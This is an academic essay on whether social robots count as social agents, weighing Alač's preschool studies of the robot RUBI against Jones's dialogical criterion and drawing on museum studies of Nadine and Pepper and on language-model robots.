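Alač and colleagues expected readers to compare RUBI with a puppet, and they admit that the researcher's role was similar to a puppeteer's, although the researcher had not planned to work RUBI by hand that day. But Greg had met RUBI when it moved and responded, and he brought that experience to this scene. People who watch a puppet also know that somebody controls it, whereas roboticists want their robot to seem independent and so keep out of sight. Ordinary speech reflects this difference, since calling someone a puppet means that another person controls them, while calling someone a robot means that they act mechanically but on their own.

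These differences help explain why Greg approached RUBI as he did, but they mostly concern what people had experienced and believed. The operator is still the one acting even if the audience cannot see the operator and so knows less about who is acting. For much the same reason, Jones discusses a comparison between social robotics and stage magic, where the effect depends on hiding the apparatus.

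Alač and colleagues have a stronger argument when they compare the robot with other objects. A 2008 study had reported that AIBO relieved loneliness in a care home as well as a live dog. The roboticist Sara Kiesler wondered whether the effect came from the person who brought the robot, and proposed a comparison with someone who stopped by with a candy bar. Alač and colleagues answer that the visitor would behave differently with a candy bar, so the swap would change the whole encounter. At the preschool, the adults held up the toys and named them, but they looked RUBI in the face and showed emotion towards it. RUBI therefore affected people's behaviour in ways that the toy pizza did not.

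Alač and colleagues also deny that RUBI's social character was a "mere construction". The phrase suggests that the designers projected it onto a separate object, whereas the researcher's moves depended on a toddler's. The robot "is in fact social", they write, although its social character does not lie wholly inside its body or its programming. This argument works against anyone who thinks the roboticist staged the scene. It is weaker against Jones, who gives Greg at least as much initiative as they do. Twenty-two footballers coordinate their movements around a ball, and no single player controls the match, but that does not make the ball a player. Alač and colleagues could reply that nobody says thank you on behalf of a ball. RUBI had the recipient's place in the game. Jones disagrees with them about whether that is enough to make it an actor, and more detail about the scene would not settle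 the question.

Alač's later work gives more weight to the robot as an object. Alač (2016), in *Social Robots*, argues that people treat an educational robot as a thing and a social agent at the same time, and that its agency and its material character depend on each other. According to a note in the paper, the teachers wanted children to see the robot as something like the toys and teaching materials in the classroom. The pizza scene fits this double treatment well, because the researcher made RUBI greet Greg by picking up its hand like an object. In *Points to and shakes the robot's hand*, Alač declines to define sociality in general and considers only how the participants treat the robot. Jones would have little to dispute if Alač claimed only that, but she also states that the robot is in fact social.

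### The robots that nobody would talk about

The second episode began as an experiment in which the team tried to remove their own influence, because they expected critics to say that a preschool was too complex for a rigorous study. The lead researcher sat in a rocking chair and pretended to read, with two small, almost identical robots on the floor beside him. A hidden operator made one robot move and giggle in response to the toddlers, while the other stayed still as a control.

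A toddler called Philana came in, pointed at a robot and said "Look", but the researcher looked at his book. He did smile and acknowledge the balls, cars and books that the toddlers showed him, and when the teacher joined in with the robots he corrected her. The toddlers paid the robots less and less attention. Tansy glanced at one when it moved and then usually looked away. Cary stood behind the researcher, where she could watch the robot without him seeing her. Eventually they all left. The session made the adults so uncomfortable that they didn't go back to the preschool for a long time, and the researcher said that not intervening had itself been an intervention. Alač and colleagues conclude that a robot's movements attract attention but cannot sustain its social character unless people respond to them.

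This was a single session with different robots from the one Greg met, and the researcher came closer to discouraging the toddlers than to staying neutral. They may have lost interest in the robot or done what they thought he wanted, though Cary's hiding place suggests that she, at least, was still interested. The episode is still awkward for engineers who think sociality is built into the machine. Even with a person choosing its responses, the robot failed to keep the toddlers engaged, whereas a robot with flat batteries had done so because the adults joined in.

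The contrast is less useful for distinguishing Alač's reading from Jones's, since both expect the people to matter more than the machinery. Some of the details favour Jones. The toddlers treated the researcher's refusal to respond as a move in a separate game, which Alač and colleagues call the "ignoring game". Cary hid from the researcher, as though he might have an opinion about what she was doing, but apparently not from the robot.

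Alač was in the room with her camera. Alač and colleagues write that the toddlers had learned she would not join in and came to treat her as a "non-person", although a couple of times that day they looked towards her when the researcher failed to respond. If being social depends on how a group treats someone, she had lost her social character much as the robots had. Alač and colleagues answer that humans and robots still take part in different language games, Wittgenstein's term for the activities in which words have their use. Jones's criterion explains the difference more plainly. Alač could have put down the camera and objected to being ignored, whereas the robot's operator made it giggle.

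## Does a robot need a voice of its own to be social?

Jones states her criterion several times, and not always with the same strength. Her abstract requires only a capacity to take part in dialogical action, whereas her conclusion requires a truly social robot actually to take part, and to do so "autonomously and inescapably". She never sets out the argument for this step by step, but her text supports the following reconstruction:

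1. Agency is a property of social acts, so to ask what makes a robot a social agent is to ask what makes an act social.
2. A social act is dialogical: the participants take a stance, and others recognise them as taking one.
3. Only someone with a point of view can take a stance.
4. A robot with no point of view of its own is therefore not an authentic social agent, however people treat it.

Jones states the first step explicitly and applies it to both humans and robots. The third is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement concerns the second. Strangers queueing at a bus stop are surely doing something social, although none of them is expressing a view. Jones could reply that they all rely on a shared rule, and that they will soon express a view if someone pushes in. Robots could keep the same order without being able to resent a queue-jumper.

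### Infants and the meaning of "social"

Jones writes that a two-year-old has yet to grow into the space of dialogical action. If being social requires dialogical action, then Greg, the toddler who gave RUBI the toy pizza, would seem not to be social either, which would be absurd. Jones could reply that her abstract states the criterion only for artificial agents, but this is a weak defence, since she also ties what makes a human social and what makes a robot social to the same question.

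Her description of Greg gives her a better answer, because she interprets his letting go of the toy as an assertion of autonomy. On this reading he already takes part, with adult help, just as a learner is already driving even if the instructor has a second brake pedal. But RUBI had help too, so Jones needs a reason to count assisted participation for Greg and not for the robot. One possible reason, based on the scene, is that the teacher who kept guessing what Greg wanted could be wrong, whereas RUBI had no gratitude for the researcher to misjudge when he said thank you on its behalf.

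A second worry is that Jones defines "social" so narrowly that no robot of her time could have qualified. But she accepts that sociality comes in degrees, so "truly" and "authentically" presumably mark the top of a scale, and a robot could still be social in a weaker sense. Voss (2021), in *More Than Machines?*, a study of how people describe robots as living or lifeless, reports a similar scale of agency from the sociologist Werner Rammert. At the lowest level, a thing merely has effects, as a speed bump does. At the next, it could have acted differently, and at the highest, it acts intentionally and reflects on what it does. Jones's criterion concerns only the highest level.

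Jones also appeals to ordinary language. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that it would "go against the grain" to speak in the same way of believing that a man is suffering and believing that he isn't an automaton, and she adds that outside certain intellectual circles extending agency to a robot "still" goes against the grain. But usage changes, as she concedes by writing "still". A better argument for her definition is that it marks a real difference between a participant whom others can hold to what it says and one whom they cannot. Someone could accept that difference but call it answerability and use "social" as Alač does, in which case much of the dispute between Jones and Alač would be over a word.

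### Can anyone tell whether a robot qualifies?

If the dialogical space is unobservable, as Jones says, nobody could show that RUBI had not entered it or that another robot had. In practice she is less strict, since she finds a power struggle in a printed transcript and lists signs that would appear if a robot entered the space. People would care whether the robot liked them, feel rude if they didn't thank it, and take offence if it was rude to them.

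A researcher could look for all of these signs, but they are facts about the people, and the criterion is about the robot. A child may feel bad about not saying goodnight to a teddy bear, but Jones would not conclude that the bear has a point of view. She notes that American soldiers have held funerals for broken machines, and that such attachment need not mean the machine can return it. The signs could therefore show that people had made room for a robot in the dialogical space without showing that the robot was taking part.

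Even the human side of the interaction is hard to interpret. Voss points out that researchers often fail to ask whether people who treat a robot as alive believe it is alive or only act as if they do. In the best-known experiments on the subject, by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, people applied social rules to computers, but none of them said that anyone should treat a computer as a person.

We can't observe another person's point of view directly either, so we judge by what they do over time, such as whether they keep a promise or protest when we misrepresent them. Jones could apply the same standard to robots, which would make her criterion testable, though as fallible as our judgments of people. She would then need to specify which conduct counts, which she doesn't do in the paper.

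### Visitors and talking robots

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Jones's paper. Researchers have continued to work on her question, but the two museum studies most relevant to it discuss Alač's work without citing Jones.

In *Robots as addressable non-persons*, Muhle (2024) analysed the first 33 seconds of an encounter in a computer museum. The robot, Nadine, is modelled on its developer and sits behind a desk with a sign saying "Talk to me!" When a man came in, Nadine raised its head and waved, and he smiled, nodded and walked over. Then the robot froze, still looking at where he had been. He stopped smiling and read the sign. A woman joined him, and he told her quietly that he didn't know what to ask. She leaned over the microphone and, without a greeting, asked Nadine how old it was. The man laughed. Nadine replied that it looked thirty but dated from 2015, and he told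 it that it looked fifty. A couple of minutes later they left without saying goodbye.

Muhle calls Nadine an "addressable non-person". The visitors expected it to understand and answer questions, as a person would, but they didn't behave as if it had feelings or a public self-image to protect. The sociologist Erving Goffman had used "non-person" for people whom others treat as absent. His examples included foreign travellers who don't understand the local language, whereas Nadine did understand it and still received no courtesy.

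This is nearly the reverse of the rudeness Jones expects people to feel towards a truly social robot. The category also fits her distinction between taking a turn and taking a stance, since Nadine took its turns but the visitors treated it as having no stance to offend. Muhle writes that the robot accepted this treatment by answering without protest. Jones would probably object that a robot can't let an insult pass unless it could have taken offence.

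The encounter was atypical in some respects, however. Only 19 of the project's 203 recorded encounters involved no spoken exchange. Visitors skipped the greeting in about 40 per cent of cases, so most apparently greeted the robot, and fewer than one in five teased it as this pair did. A greeting may only be habit, or a way of finding out what the machine can do, but the visitors who greeted the robot fit Jones's argument less well than the couple Muhle chose.

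Muhle also criticises theorists on both sides for deciding in advance who belongs to the social world, when people settle this for themselves as they go along and may settle it differently in future. This criticism applies to Jones as well. She would have to answer that people can be wrong about a robot, as the café visitors were when they forgot that an operator was controlling the android.

In *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) studied Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to converse on many topics without a human operator. They recorded 200 encounters with it at a science museum in Paris in July 2022 and looked for moments when a bystander explained to the person talking with Pepper what the robot was doing.

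In one exchange, a man asked Pepper for a joke and it said nothing. Two people behind him explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told him that if he wanted it to stop dancing, he should say "stop dancing". He did, and it replied that it couldn't, because it wasn't dancing. Everyone laughed at the contradiction, which probably came from the robot's programming, and one of the bystanders said the robot was trolling him.

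In another, Pepper explained its name to a family, and a girl laughed. The robot said "Pardon?", as it was programmed to do whenever it heard sound without recognisable words. The girl shouted that she hadn't said anything. The adults told her that the robot had introduced itself and that she should do the same, so she gave her name. As in the scene with Greg, adults used a robot to teach a child manners. This time the robot spoke for itself, but the adults still supplied the meaning of what it said.

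Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that calling a robot social before anyone has met it hides the work that bystanders do to make its behaviour fit. While doing this work, bystanders usually turned to one another and talked about Pepper in the third person, so the robot had no part in deciding what it had meant. This supports Jones's claim that people provide the dialogue. In the first exchange they also provided the stance, since trolling requires an intention to tease. Rudaz and Licoppe deliberately collected such moments, so their study does not show what share of Pepper's remarks bystanders had to make fit.

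Alač, Gluzman and colleagues (2020), in *Talking to a Toaster*, make a similar point about home voice assistants. They describe these devices as commercial social robots whose "need for other voices" shows that they are incomplete. They resist "a return to the individual", in the words of their subtitle, and hold that talk is always a joint product, to which even silent bystanders contribute. If so, no human speaker has a voice that is entirely their own, but Jones doesn't need a robot to have one either. Marková's co-authors are still answerable for their own words. For example, a dinner guest may owe half her argument to the people who interrupted her, but they can still ask her the next day whether she meant it.

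### Depictions or real agents

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer offer a different explanation of why people talk to things they know to be machines. They argue that people treat a robot much as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They distinguish the raw machine, the features of it that represent something, and the character people imagine from those features, and say that people move easily between the three. When a drinks robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" to a woman in Denmark, she raised her glass and answered, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. A moment later she was talking about it in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude if it were a person.

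The journal published the article with commentaries, several of which argued that robots are real social agents. Orgs and Cross wrote that when Smooth offers someone an object, one physical agent is genuinely interacting socially with another, so Smooth is not posing as a social agent. Eng, Chi and Gray wrote that people see robots as real social agents, especially when they interact with them. Stibel and Barrett left the question of what a real agent is to philosophers, and the question of when people perceive one to psychologists.

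Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, replied that only "a living being" that can deal socially with people counts as a genuine social agent. This settles the matter by definition far more completely than Jones does, because no machine could qualify unless it were alive. They also argued that saying people see a robot as a real agent implies that it isn't one. That doesn't follow, because a manager whose colleagues see her as fair may in fact be fair.

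Their reply is stronger on emotion. Owners of the robot dog AIBO have called it a pal and a member of the family, and some commentators took such feelings as evidence against the theory. Clark and Fischer answer that people cry real tears at films, so feelings can be genuine even when the character is imaginary.

Clark and Fischer agree with Jones about make-believe, but add that people recognise a robot's makers and owners, who are responsible for it, as well as the character it depicts. This explains why a customer who hears a recorded apology complains to the company. Their theory is less helpful with Orgs and Cross's example, in which Smooth really did deliver a glass of water and the woman drank it. Jones could accept that Smooth delivered the water but ask whether it made an offer, since someone who makes an offer can feel hurt when the other person refuses.

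### Robots that use language models

In 2021, Voss wrote that robots with relatively good interaction abilities were usually remote-controlled or followed a script. A robot can now speak through a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation. Such a robot needs neither an operator nor a script, so Jones's complaint about hidden operators does not apply to it.

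This doesn't settle whether the robot is autonomous in Jones's sense. The philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and colleagues allow that people could interact socially with robots that are "autonomous in the sense intended". *Carving Up Participation* questions how anything non-living could meet that condition, since the intended sense centres on living things that produce and maintain themselves. Jones doesn't require the robot to be alive, but she does require it to take part "inescapably". If this means that a participant can't step outside the relationship, a language model has difficulty meeting the requirement, because its owner can delete a conversation and start again as if nothing had happened. A man who insults his sister at dinner can't undo the insult that way.

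Fluent conversation doesn't show whether a robot has a stance of its own. In *Dialogue with robots*, Kennington, Inoue and colleagues (2025) use "dialogue" to mean natural communication, which they expect will let people and robots work together in industry without tedious technical training. A warehouse worker who asks a robot for the second pallet needs it to understand her request, which doesn't require it to have opinions.

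Robots of this kind can reasonably be said to take stances. A language model can disagree with a user, give reasons, refuse a request and keep to its answer under pressure. If the user points out that it said the opposite ten minutes earlier, it can defend the change or admit a mistake. A recorded apology can do none of this. If taking a stance means making such moves and responding to challenges, the robot has one, at least while the conversation lasts. Anyone who objects that it has no real point of view behind the words has to explain how we would detect one.

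The case against a model having a voice of its own starts from how easily its stance changes. The same model can defend a policy in one conversation while attacking it in another, and a line of instructions from the company can reverse its position in both. A barrister also argues whichever side she is hired for, but she has her own opinions outside court and can lose her reputation by lying in it. Hermans's idea of a self with many voices doesn't remove this difference, because the smoker who bargains with herself has to live with whatever her voices agree on, while a model that writes out both sides of the same argument has no health at stake.

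The robot's talk may still seem to come from someone. In her article on Bakhtin, Jones explains that he warned scholars not to confuse their image of a text's author with the person who wrote it. People who talk with a language model probably form such an image too, although no individual wrote the reply. The robot's words may well have a voice in Bakhtin's sense, but not in the sense Jones's criterion requires.

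The case against seems stronger at present, mainly because people don't hold robots answerable for what they say. If a care robot tells a patient to skip her tablets and she falls ill, it can apologise fluently, but her family will hold the manufacturer or the care home responsible. Better memory would help somewhat, since a robot that remembered the patient for years and kept to what it had told her would be harder to describe as having no position. But it would still need something to lose by breaking its word, or some other reason for people to blame it.

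The Paris study cannot show how people treat such robots, because its Pepper dates from before fluent chatbots were in wide use. It would be worth repeating the study with a language model to see whether bystanders would still tell each other what the robot meant. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues, however, that studying how people interact with a technology does not explain what makes a robot social. It urges HRI researchers to answer that question using theories from cognitive science, since the answer distinguishes their robots from other technology people use.
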